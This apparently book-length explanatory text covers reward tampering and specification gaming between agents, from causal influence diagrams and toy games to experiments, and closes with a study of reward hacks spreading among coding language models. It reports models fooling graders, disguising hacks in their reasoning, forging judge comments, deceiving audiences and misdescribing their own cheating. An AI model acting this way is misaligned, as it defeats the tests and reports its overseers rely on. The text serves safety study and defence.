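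An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if it can change X and doing so raises its utility. X must therefore lie on a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point the same way:

decision → … → X → … → utility.

The calorie system has no such incentive to change the step count, because no path of arrows leads from its recommendation to the step count. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the change may be worthless given the actual numbers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses diagrams only to rule out incentives.

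### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply this method to a small gridworld, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around and the designers want only diamonds in a goal area. At each step the agent earns

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them. The agent can also switch each value between −1 and +1 by standing on that value's square.

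An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets the reward for both diamonds and rocks to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it earns 3 per step, while the intended function would give −1. The agent can also tamper with the feedback that trains its reward function, by walking around the user so that the user never corrects the function.

In another version, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in that view. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square, like taping a picture to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling its view with fakes and going to the goal area. The reward function still works correctly, but the agent has given it false input.

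These conclusions describe what an optimal agent would do in a tiny invented world. They don't show how often training would produce such behaviour.

### Adding a second agent

An ordinary influence diagram has a single decision-maker, so any other agent must appear as a chance node. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a problem becomes strategic only when several agents make decisions in response to one another. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed multi-agent influence diagrams, which allow for this by assigning each decision and utility node to an agent.

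Everitt and colleagues already need such a diagram for one agent whose reward function may change, because they treat the agent at each time step as a separate player. The path of interest runs as follows:

agent 1's action → agent 2's reward function → agent 2's action → state → agent 1's reward.

Agent 1 may want to preserve its reward function so that its later self, agent 2, pursues the same goal. If agent 2 is a different agent with other goals, the same path can give agent 1 a reason to change agent 2's reward function.

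For agent A to gain by altering agent B's rewards or observations, A must be able to affect them, B's policy must respond to them, and B's behaviour must affect A's utility. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows explicitly what an agent's policy depends on. It adds a node for each agent's decision rule and for the process that sets every other variable, with arrows showing which of these an agent takes into account when it chooses its policy.

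Their framework also distinguishes changes made before the agents choose their policies from changes made afterwards. If A alters B's reward beforehand and B knows, B can choose a different policy, but if A alters it afterwards, B keeps the policy it has already chosen.

Hammond and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing work on incentive criteria covered only one agent making one decision. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025), Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani still found little research on causality in strategic settings with several agents. If B always responds to a channel in the same way, the single-agent condition applies. If both agents adapt, the game may have several equilibria, and A may have the incentive in only some of them.

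### A worked example

In an invented example, agent A earns 10 when it has a market to itself and 4 when agent B competes. B receives a reward of 4 for competing but also loses 1, and it gets 0 if it stays out. Before B decides, A can give up 2 to remove B's reward of 4.

In the diagram, an arrow runs from A's decision to B's reward function, and from there to B's decision and B's utility. B's decision has arrows to both agents' utilities. A's decision also has an arrow straight to A's utility, because tampering costs money. The path that creates the incentive is

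A tampers → B's reward for competing → B's decision → A's utility.

After the tampering, B would earn −1 by competing, so it stays out and A earns 10 − 2 = 8. Without tampering, B competes and A earns 4. Any one of the changes in the table removes A's incentive to tamper, assuming that the deduction for tampering applies even when the attempt has no effect.

| Single change | A's payoff with tampering | A's payoff without |
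|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| A can't reach B's reward | 2 | 4 |
| B's policy doesn't respond to the reward | 2 | 4 |
| B's competition doesn't affect A | 8 | 10 |
| Tampering costs 7 | 3 | 4 |
| A earns 9 when B competes | 8 | 9 |

Blocking A's access, fixing B's policy or separating the markets removes an arrow from the path. Raising the cost of tampering enough, or reducing the harm from competition enough, leaves the path in place but makes tampering unprofitable. If B responds only with probability p, A's average gain from tampering is 6p − 2, so tampering is profitable on average when p is above 1/3.

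Securing A's own reward would make no difference, because that reward already measures A's earnings correctly. A's behavior is specification gaming for A's designers, if they wanted it to win by competing well, and reward tampering for B's designers, even though B did not do the tampering.

Removing an arrow can itself have unwelcome effects, because the agents then choose new policies. Hammond and colleagues model two home insurers that charge £244 to existing customers and £206 to new ones. A proposed British rule would bar insurers from charging the two groups different prices. In the model, one firm responds by charging everyone £288 and the other £250, and the average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23. If switching insurers also becomes free, both firms charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72. The model is highly simplified, but a designer who cuts a link between two learning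 agents may also cause unwelcome effects as the agents adapt.

### Rewards, training signals and observations

How B responds depends on which of its channels A alters.

- **The reward B receives now.** If B consults its reward function when it plans, a change to that function can alter its behaviour at once. If B is a trained policy that doesn't observe its reward, nothing happens before the next update.
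- **The signal B is trained on.** This includes rewards stored for a later update and the human judgements used to train a reward model. The effect comes late but can outlast the tampering.
- **What B sees.** False observations can mislead even a frozen policy, but usually only while A keeps supplying them.

Suppose the market game lasts ten rounds. Without any tampering, A earns 40. If A pays 2 in every round to show B a false sign that the market is closed, it earns 8 per round, or 80 in total. If A instead corrupts B's training signal in the first round, B still competes in that round and A earns 2. If B then learns never to compete again, A earns 10 in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 92.

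In a one-round game, A gets a reward of 2 instead of 4 if it corrupts the training signal, so it has no reason to do it. As with steering a co-learner through ordinary play, corruption benefits A only if A's objective counts rewards after B's next update. B can limit the damage by continuing to explore, since it may then discover that competing gives it a higher reward.

A has less reason to avoid falsifying B's observations than its own. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent may need them to be accurate in order to plan. Deceiving B leaves A's own observations accurate.

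### Trade, persuasion and signalling

Much ordinary behaviour follows the same kind of path as tampering. A Pong player has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent can't reach it, but nobody would call that tampering. Whether behaviour counts as tampering depends on how the designers meant each channel to work.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of these intentions. An agent tampers with a reward function if its influence breaks the conditions under which the user expected that function to match the intended one. It tampers with the function's input if it pushes the relationship between observations and the relevant facts outside the intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but the change is within that range and so isn't tampering.

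Trade doesn't change B's reward function. A could pay B 3.5 to stay out of the market, which would leave A with 6.5 and B with 3.5 instead of 3. B would accept because its existing reward function values the money. Under tampering, B ends up with 0 by its original reward function, when competing would have earned it 3. The payment might still be objectionable for other reasons, such as breaking competition law. In some experiments, agents can learn to pay one another directly in reward, but there the designers have deliberately let agents affect each other's rewards.

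Persuasion works through B's observations. If A shows B accurate figures for a shrinking market, B can make a better decision by its own standards. Forging the figures would be input tampering. Accurate but selective figures are harder to classify. Manheim's account of filtering treats hiding evidence as an attack, but everyone may expect a seller to leave out a rival's advantages.

Hammond and colleagues describe a hiring game in which signalling can remain honest. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm sees only whether they went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, while university costs hard workers 1 and lazy workers 2. In one equilibrium, half the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires every graduate and 80 per cent of the others. Lazy workers don't go because they average 4 without a degree and would get 3 with one.

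If a lazy worker could forge a degree at no cost, the worker's payoff would be 5. Earning a degree and forging one both influence what the firm sees, but a degree is informative because of its connection to the cost of earning it, and forgery breaks that connection.

Deception alone isn't tampering. When a poker player bluffs, the opponent sees the bet correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Changing the cards on the opponent's screen would be tampering, because the rules require the screen to show the real cards.

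### Designs that remove the incentive

One remedy is for an agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that it doesn't count the higher rewards a changed function would give. Everitt and colleagues, who trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, distinguish two versions. An agent that anticipates how its later self will act may protect its current function, so in the gridworld it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function will determine all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds.

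Neither version protects B, because A's current reward function already assigns 8 to tampering with B and 4 to leaving B alone. B's presence can even weaken the protection for A's own reward function. That protection holds only if the function affects the world solely through A's actions. If B can read the function, A may gain by rewriting it to convince B that A will cooperate.

One remedy for false inputs, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can know that they are fake, and a reward function that reads its beliefs correctly won't count them. The remedy is less useful when A deceives B, because B doesn't know about the tampering and may believe the false inputs.

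Decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, protects a supervisor's feedback from tampering. Suppose an agent tampers with the feedback half the time and works the other half. The supervisor would honestly rate working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10.

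Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Half the ratings still carry the extra 10, but both actions are equally likely to receive it when rated. Working now averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours working. The agent learns to maximise immediate approval, so the supervisor has to consider an action's long-term consequences when rating it.

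Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which feedback passes through physical objects that the agent can disturb. Standard reinforcement learning agents learned to tamper with their own feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

Training A with decoupled approval will stop it from tampering with B's reward only if A's supervisor recognises that kind of tampering and disapproves of it. A supervisor who judges A by its earnings would still prefer 8 to 4. Training B with decoupled approval doesn't solve the problem either, because A can corrupt the ratings for just one action. Suppose B's supervisor would honestly rate competing at 3 and staying out at 0. If A subtracts 4 from every rating of competing, B receives −1 for competing and 0 for staying out, so it learns to stay out, whichever action it carried out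 when the ratings were given.

Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, adapt better to two agents. Designers mark as delicate any variables that the agent should not use as a means to its goal. Training then ignores any effect of an action that passes through those variables. If B's reward is delicate, A's training evaluates tampering as though B's reward were unchanged and B still competed. Tampering is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, compared with 4 for leaving B alone.

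This works no matter who owns the channel, but designers have to identify every delicate variable and estimate what would have happened without the agent's influence on it. If they protect B's reward but forget its observations, A can still earn 8 by deceiving B. If they mark all of B's observations as delicate, A also gets no credit for giving B useful information.

The method also gives A no reason to protect B's reward from accidental damage. Suppose A could raise its earnings by 1 by building a new warehouse, but the construction would cut the cable that carries B's reward. A's training would assign a value of 5 to building the warehouse and 4 to leaving the site alone, so A would build it.

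## Experiments in which agents pay, signal to and mislead one another

An influence diagram can show that one agent would gain by altering another's rewards or observations, but experiments are needed to find out whether learning systems do so. The oldest relevant case is a program whose parts competed for credit.

### A rule that claimed other rules' discoveries

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each heuristic had a score called its Worth, and other things being equal, the program preferred to run heuristics with higher Worth. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible score, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. He eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

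This is reward tampering, because H59 changed the record that determined credit. Lenat had not offered the heuristics this option, but they could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added, so he finally moved a small part of it to a protected level that they couldn't change. Eurisko generated many rules, and its scoring favoured one that happened to claim credit, so H59 was not an agent planning to raise its score. Lenat's account is a single paragraph and doesn't show the rule.

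Eurisko also found loopholes that Lenat welcomed. With his help, it designed fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. In this game, a hit on a ship's crew reduces it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare, so this exploit served his objective, whereas H59 only corrupted the measure of which heuristics were useful.

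### Programs that buy and sell control

*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) proposed the Hayek Machine, a different way to assign credit. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, in which each agent is a small program with some money. One agent at a time owns the world, and only the owner can act on it. In each auction, the highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts on the world, and collects any reward from the world plus the next winning bid. Agents that make enough money create mutated copies of themselves, while those whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

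Suppose agent A buys the world for 3 and does part of a task. B buys it from A for 6 and does some more. C then buys it from B for 8, finishes the task and collects a reward of 10. The three agents make profits of 3, 2 and 2. If B had undone A's work instead, no sensible agent would have paid B 8, and B would have lost money.

The system depends on three conditions: everything belongs to some agent, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system gets from the world. Baum and Durdanovic contrast this with Eurisko, which did not enforce property rights, and with John Holland's classifier systems, where several rules are active at once and usually share the reward. A rule in a classifier system can profit from being active when the reward arrives, even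 if its action made the result worse.

They also tested the system without these rules. When they deliberately broke the conservation of money in various ways, the agents evolved to exploit any means of "creating money" without solving the problems. In other runs, they weakened property rights by choosing the winning bidder at random, with higher bids more likely to win. In these runs, the system never solved block-stacking problems with more than six blocks, while the intact economy solved problems with hundreds.

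*Economy of Minds* (2026) applies the same design to agents that share one frozen language model but have different prompts, bids and wealth. The tasks include mathematics, finance and computer hardware design, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*. A bookkeeping error that created money could presumably favour prompts that exploit it, as happened with programs in Hayek.

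### Gifts that agents learned to avoid

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents give each other reward directly. Ten agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer nearby, and an area that has lost all its apples stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam, which splits a gift of 1 point among all the agents in range, and tried three rules for paying for it:

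- With zero-sum gifts, the giver loses 1 point.
- With a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 points per episode at no cost to itself.
- With a replenishable budget, an agent can give away 1 more point for every 2 apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents spent a long period stripping the area of apples and earning little. They recovered by removing one another until few enough remained for the apples to grow back. Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse, but agents with zero-sum gifts avoided it and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

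Lupu and Precup think much of the benefit came from a side effect of random actions early in training, rather than from agents learning to reward each other for restraint. These random actions sometimes include gifts, which lose the giver a point if anyone is in range. Agents can avoid this loss by first removing the agents in front of them, which gives them early practice with the beam they later need to prevent overharvesting. Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint for a while, but deliberate giving had almost stopped by the end of training under all three rules.

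The budgets created a risk similar to the one in Hayek. Ten agents with 40 points each could add 400 points per episode that did not come from collecting apples, and Lupu and Precup warn that such gifts could distract agents from the task. The gifts did not distract them, probably because an agent gains from giving only if others give back. The agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not single out those who returned a gift.

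Gifts may do more to support cooperation in games with several equilibria. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) report in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that gifts can guide selfish agents in such games towards outcomes that are better for the group.

### Learning what to pay for

A gift usually benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward within one episode and therefore tends to miss this benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address the problem with a method called LIO, a form of opponent shaping. Besides its policy, each LIO agent has an incentive function that looks at what the others do and decides how much reward to give them. The recipient maximises

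its reward from the environment + the incentives it receives,

and the giver adjusts its incentive function to maximise

its own environment return after the recipient's update − α × the incentives it gave,

where α sets the weight of the cost.

In the Escape Room, one of the test games, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents hold a lever. An agent loses 1 point for any other change of position. With two agents, the best possible total is 9, since one earns 10 and the other loses 1 by moving to the lever. LIO agents came close to this, while ordinary learners ended with negative reward. Ordinary learners with an extra "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

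In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent removes waste from a river. One LIO agent learned to clean, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. When Yang and colleagues tested the rewarding agent with scripted partners, they found that late in training it had also begun to reward cleaning attempts that missed the waste. They suspect that it had forgotten the difference because the partner it trained with no longer missed. A partner that was still exploring could have learned to collect the reward without doing the work, much as policies exploit an evaluator that has forgotten an earlier fault.

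The same method produced a less equal result in the prisoner's dilemma when only one of the two agents could give incentives. The payoffs were the same as in the LOLA experiments, so a lone cooperator gets −3 and mutual defection gives each agent −2. The LIO agent learned to defect while rewarding its partner, an ordinary learner, for cooperating. When the LIO agent defects, the partner gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, so it does better to cooperate if doing so earns it more than 1 in extra incentives. With an incentive of 1.2, the partner's total reward is −1.8, compared with −2 from mutual defection.

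If the partner's designers value the payment, this is a fair trade. If they care only about the environment's reward, their agent earns −3 instead of −2, and the payment has led it away from its intended objective. The payment isn't deducted from the reward used to train the LIO agent's policy; only the training of its incentive function takes it into account. In Hayek, by contrast, a buyer always loses what the seller gains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recipients can't refuse incentives and that preventing agents from using them to exploit others is an open problem, which they link to reward tampering.

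### Robots that accept any payment

In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) programmed one robot in a simulated LIO team to misbehave in several ways, including by abusing its incentives. The robots add every incoming incentive to their reward without checking whether the amount is plausible.

In one attack, the robot keeps sending incentives to influence the others but ignores the ones it receives, so the others can't induce it to use the lever, which would reduce its reward. In the Escape Room, it consistently earned more reward than the others, and the team also learned faster. Training reached the best total after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two robots, and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four. Learning may be faster because a robot that can't be induced to use the lever settles early who will go through the door. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best total requires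 both robots to cooperate, the misbehaving robot did well but the pair's total was poor.

The other attack on the reward channel sent everyone a constant incentive of 50, far more than the game can give. The other robots stopped cooperating, and the success rate collapsed. They received large rewards for achieving nothing, but the attacker did not benefit, because it still needed them to open the door.

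Nikkhoo and colleagues argue that the fake payments are so much larger than all the other rewards that training no longer changes the policy. But a payment that is the same for every action leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Another possible explanation is that the Escape Room ends when a robot goes through the door, so the robots lose 50 in reward for each step they could have continued. Training would then reward them for not finishing, as it did the imitation agents that idled to collect more reward.

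Capping the incentives a receiver accepts at 2 per step, the most that Yang and colleagues' incentive functions can pay each recipient in the Escape Room, would have prevented this attack. A cap would not stop a robot from ignoring the incentives it receives. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that a central unit could manage the payments instead. Their results show how much damage an unchecked channel allows, but not whether a learning agent would discover either attack.

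### Workers who timed their income

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained worker agents alongside a planner that set their taxes. The workers gathered materials, traded and built houses to earn income, while the planner earned reward for balancing equality and productivity. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their total tax.

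This saves tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 100 of a year's income and 10 per cent on the rest. Two workers each earn 200 over two years.

| | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 100 each year | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Earns 200, then nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The second worker pays the high rate on only 100 of income and saves 30 in tax. If the rates were reversed, with 10 per cent on the first 100 and 40 per cent above that, the steady worker would pay 20 in total and the alternating worker 50. The planner's choice of rates therefore created the opportunity to save tax by alternating.

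The planner's tax rule treated each period separately, and the workers exploited this by changing when they earned their income. This was specification gaming, not tampering with the planner's observations, because the workers did not forge anything. Zheng and colleagues report that the learned taxes still improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over standard policies, so the gaming did not cancel out the planner's advantage.

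### Signals that hide or mislead

Agents can also influence each other through what they reveal. Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller (2009) evolved robots that searched for food and could emit a blue light that the others could see. At first, the robots emitted light at random. Since successful robots gathered around the food, the light was brightest there and attracted competitors. The robots soon evolved to emit less light near food, though they never hid its location completely. The researchers did not reward concealment directly, but the robots competed for the same food.

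An outright lie works only if the listener believes it, and an opponent often does better by ignoring the message. Partners that share a reward, by contrast, can invent a code because both gain from understanding it. Kris Cao and colleagues (2018) found that selfish negotiating agents could use formal proposals effectively, but not symbols with no fixed meaning. Agents that shared each other's interests learned to use both.

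The negotiating bots that Lewis and colleagues trained had an advantage here because they had first learned what words meant from human conversations. Some of them pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. The researchers had not designed this tactic, which, like a bluff in poker, was deception but not tampering.

### Language models that misreport

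Language models already share a language, so they can mislead one another without having to develop one. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for simulated audiences, which were also played by a language model. In a sales task, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. The models produced deceptive content even when instructed to remain truthful. Training rewarded success with the audience rather than false claims, but the audience could not check the product.

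Other experiments make deception part of the task. Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play *Among Us*, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest and have to avoid being identified. The models lied to one another over many turns. Researchers can use the game to measure how well models deceive and to test deception detectors, but it gives little evidence of whether models would deceive when the task doesn't call for it.

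Kenton and colleagues' solver added fake judge comments to its solutions, which comes closer to tampering with a shared record. The solver could not change the judge's actual verdict, but it could add false evidence of a verdict to the document. Rewarding the solver for winning the judge's approval encouraged this forgery, although no one had trained it specifically to forge text.

### Who supplied the channel and the motive

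The table shows separately whether the agents found a way to influence others or the designers gave them one, and whether the agents learned to misuse it themselves.

| Experiment | Channel | How the behaviour arose |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Found in the program's own code | Emerged |
| Hayek without conservation of money | Offered, with a deliberate flaw | Emerged |
| Gifting | Offered | Avoiding forced gifts emerged |
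| LIO in the prisoner's dilemma | Offered | Emerged from training to influence others |
| PIMbot | Offered | Programmed by the researchers |
| AI Economist | Offered, as income determined the tax | Emerged |
| Foraging robots | Offered, as a light | Concealment emerged |
| Negotiating bots | Offered, as conversation | Emerged |
| Competing sales models | Offered, as sales messages | Emerged from a reward for sales |
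| *Among Us* | Offered, as conversation | Required by the game |
| Forged judge comments | Offered as a solution, but used for another purpose | Emerged from a reward for approval |

Most of these studies gave agents a channel for influencing one another, and many also gave them a strong reason to misuse it, such as a competitor to beat or a judge to persuade. The studies show that agents can learn to exploit such channels, but not how often agents would find one that designers had left open by mistake. Eurisko's H59 found its own way to get credit, but it was a single rule in a program from the early 1980s. The forged comments are more recent and more systematic, but the solver put them in text it was supposed to write and never gained access to the judge's stored verdicts or training data.

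## How reward hacks spread from one agent to another

An agent can pick up a reward hack from another agent without discovering it itself or being trained further. Language models that work in teams often read one another's code, plans and notes, and can imitate an example they have just read. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues from Meta and Duke University tested how far hacks spread this way. They first trained agents that hacked, then let other models work with them.

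### Training agents to hack

Hu and colleagues first trained four small open-weight models on about 47,000 synthetic documents. These described three tricks for making an automated grader report a pass without a correct solution, and called the tricks misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, each model went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 difficult programming tasks. Most of the reward came from a grader that all three tricks could fool.

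All four models learned to hack, even though the documents condemned it. In a separate experiment, the prompt described the tricks. Telling the models not to use them delayed hacking and reduced it a little but didn't prevent it. The models' written reasoning hid or disguised about 30 per cent of the hacks by the two Qwen models, and nearly all of those by Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A strict grader, which did not affect the reward, ran the same tests in a way that blocked the three tricks. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the flawed grader and failed the strict one. They inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label. The count misses other kinds of cheating, such as some of the Qwen models' programs that listed the expected answers, which can satisfy both graders.

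Two of the trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Gemma 3 12B, served as the sources. They mostly used different tricks.

### Copying from programs that passed

The targets were fourteen other models that had not gone through this training. Each target wrote programs for 163 new tasks after seeing three, five or ten programs that a source had written for other tasks. The prompt presented the source's programs as the team's earlier work that had passed the automated grader, and it did not mention hacking.

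The table shows how often eight of the targets produced confirmed hacks after seeing ten programs.

| Target | Qwen source | Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

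The other six targets, all open-weight models, never exceeded 0.6 per cent. A low rate can mean that a model won't copy the hack or that it can't work out how. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so the first explanation is more likely in its case, while the second may apply to the smallest models. With the Qwen source, Claude Opus 5 hacked about a fifth as often as Opus 4.7, but the experiment doesn't show what changed between the two.

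Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's hack spread further because it looked like testing material that a team might reuse. The Gemma source's hack seemed unrelated to the task.

A trained source needed both the documents and the reinforcement learning to spread its hack. With only one of the two, it rarely produced passing programs, and no target hacked in more than 2.1 per cent of its submissions. But an untrained copy of Gemma spread its hack about as well as the trained one when instructed to hack and to encourage others to do so.

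### Feedback, shared memory and plans

A test that allows only one attempt can make a model look safer than it is. In another experiment, targets whose first program failed saw the error report and could try again for up to eight rounds. Both GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had almost never copied the hack on their first attempt. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 hacked on at least one later attempt in 24.9 per cent of the tasks it had first failed, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.2 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable with the table because they exclude tasks without a failed first attempt and count a hack on any later one. GPT-5.5's rate also varied a good deal between runs.

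Hacks also spread through shared memory. A source and a target worked separately on the same tasks for 12 rounds. After each round, their programs and grades were added to a record that the target could consult. With the Qwen source, 28.7 per cent of the target's programs were hacks when the target was Opus 4.7, 11.1 per cent when it was Opus 5, and none when it was GPT-5.5.

The sources had trained only as programmers, but they also put hacks into plans they wrote in ordinary language for another model to carry out. In about 72 per cent of its plans, the Qwen source told the programmer to cheat, nearly always openly. Hu and colleagues tested these plans on 13 of the targets, leaving out GPT-5.5 because its provider's filters interfered.

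Plans had the most effect on models that had not picked up hacks from code. When the Qwen source could revise its plan after each failure, Llama 3.3 70B hacked on 40.9 per cent of tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 37.2 per cent. Neither had hacked after seeing the same source's programs. Opus 4.7, which copied code most readily, hacked on 10.4 per cent of tasks, and Opus 5 on 2.0 per cent. With an ordinary model as the planner, no programmer hacked on more than 1.0 per cent of tasks. A plan states the trick explicitly, which may be why it worked on models that had not learned it from examples. A team that tests its agents with only one kind of shared material could therefore miss the agents most at risk from another.

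### When hacks multiply and when they die out

To test whether a hack could outlast its source, Hu and colleagues built chains of six targets, using copies of a single model within each chain. The first target saw the source's programs, and each later one saw programs from the previous target that had passed the flawed grader. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks, but on tasks that the model normally solved no more than half the time, hacks persisted in several chains. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain from the Gemma source, they became more common on those tasks.

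The hacks also changed along that chain. Later programs placed the trick inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it, which another model rated as more and more persuasive. Ten programs from the end of the chain led Qwen3 235B to hack in 87.1 per cent of its submissions, compared with 15.6 per cent for the original Gemma source. No one had trained the models to write convincing excuses, but a hack with a good excuse may be more likely to be copied and so supply more of the next target's examples.

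Whether a rare hack grows more common depends on the propagation factor

R = kθ/u,

where k is the number of examples a target sees, θ is the chance that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u is the rate at which it solves tasks without hacked examples. (Strictly, u is its rate of passing the flawed grader without a confirmed hack.)

Suppose 2 per cent of the available programs are hacks and each target sees five programs. About 10 per cent of attempts will then include a hacked example. If θ is 0.1, about 1 per cent of all attempts become hacks. If u is 0.4, about 40 per cent of attempts pass honestly, so hacks make up about 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, of the programs available to the next target. R is 5 × 0.1/0.4 = 1.25, so the hack spreads. If u is 0.8 and θ is still 0.1, R is about 0.63, and the share of hacks falls from 2 per cent to about 1.25 per cent and then to 0.8 per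 cent.

Hu and colleagues prove that rare hacks grow when R is above 1 and decline when it is below 1, under these assumptions:

- Each example is an independent random draw from the previous agent's passing programs, and the same program can come up twice.
- A target's chances of hacking and of passing honestly depend only on how many hacked examples it sees, and they stay the same along the chain.
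- A target never hacks unless it has seen a hacked example.
- It sometimes passes without one, so u is above zero.

The result applies only while hacks are rare, so a hack that is already common can still spread even when R is below 1. Gemini's chain also violated the second assumption, because its comments grew more persuasive. Another theorem allows for such changes, but it applies only if conditions on growth hold at every step and each agent makes enough attempts that the hack doesn't disappear by chance.

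The estimates of R matched what happened in the chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example included a justification, and below 1 when it didn't. R was also below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of tasks and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and in all three cases the hacks died down.

Hu and colleagues then mixed correct programs into Gemini 3.1 Pro's hard-task chain. The formula predicted that hacks would stop growing when these added programs made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. The hacks multiplied with no added programs, persisted at 36 per cent, and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. Each level had only three runs, but the result suggests that a team can suppress a hack by sharing enough correct work, even if its members remain willing to cheat.

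### Who gets the work, and whose answer survives

A teammate that hacks appears to raise a team's results, whereas one that stops contributing usually lowers them. In a test of task assignment, a coordinating model could see the earlier work of four programmer models and their pass rates under the flawed grader. Several coordinators chose a hacking programmer more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model in its place, even when they had no information about size or cost. This did not require the coordinators to hack. If the team also shares its programs, giving a hacking programmer more tasks exposes the other members to more hacks.

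Another model can instead merge several answers into one. Hu and colleagues gave each merging model four programs, one from a source and three from ordinary programmers, along with their results from the flawed grader. They analysed only tasks that the source had passed. When none of the ordinary programs had passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a confirmed hack 34.5 per cent of the time with the Qwen source, and Opus 4.7 did so 42.7 per cent of the time with the Gemma source. When at least one ordinary program had passed, no merging model delivered a confirmed hack more than 1 per cent of the time. Hacks survived mainly where honest solutions were scarce, as they had in the chains.

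### Reviewing work before others see it

The simplest defence is to have programmers check their own work. Before each submission, Hu and colleagues asked the programmer whether its solution was genuine and told it to rewrite any that wasn't. This check made every programmer tested hack less, but most still hacked sometimes. A model may misjudge its own behaviour even if it can identify the tricks as hacks. After training under a prompt that forbade hacking, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B still identified the tricks as hacks when asked about them in general, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

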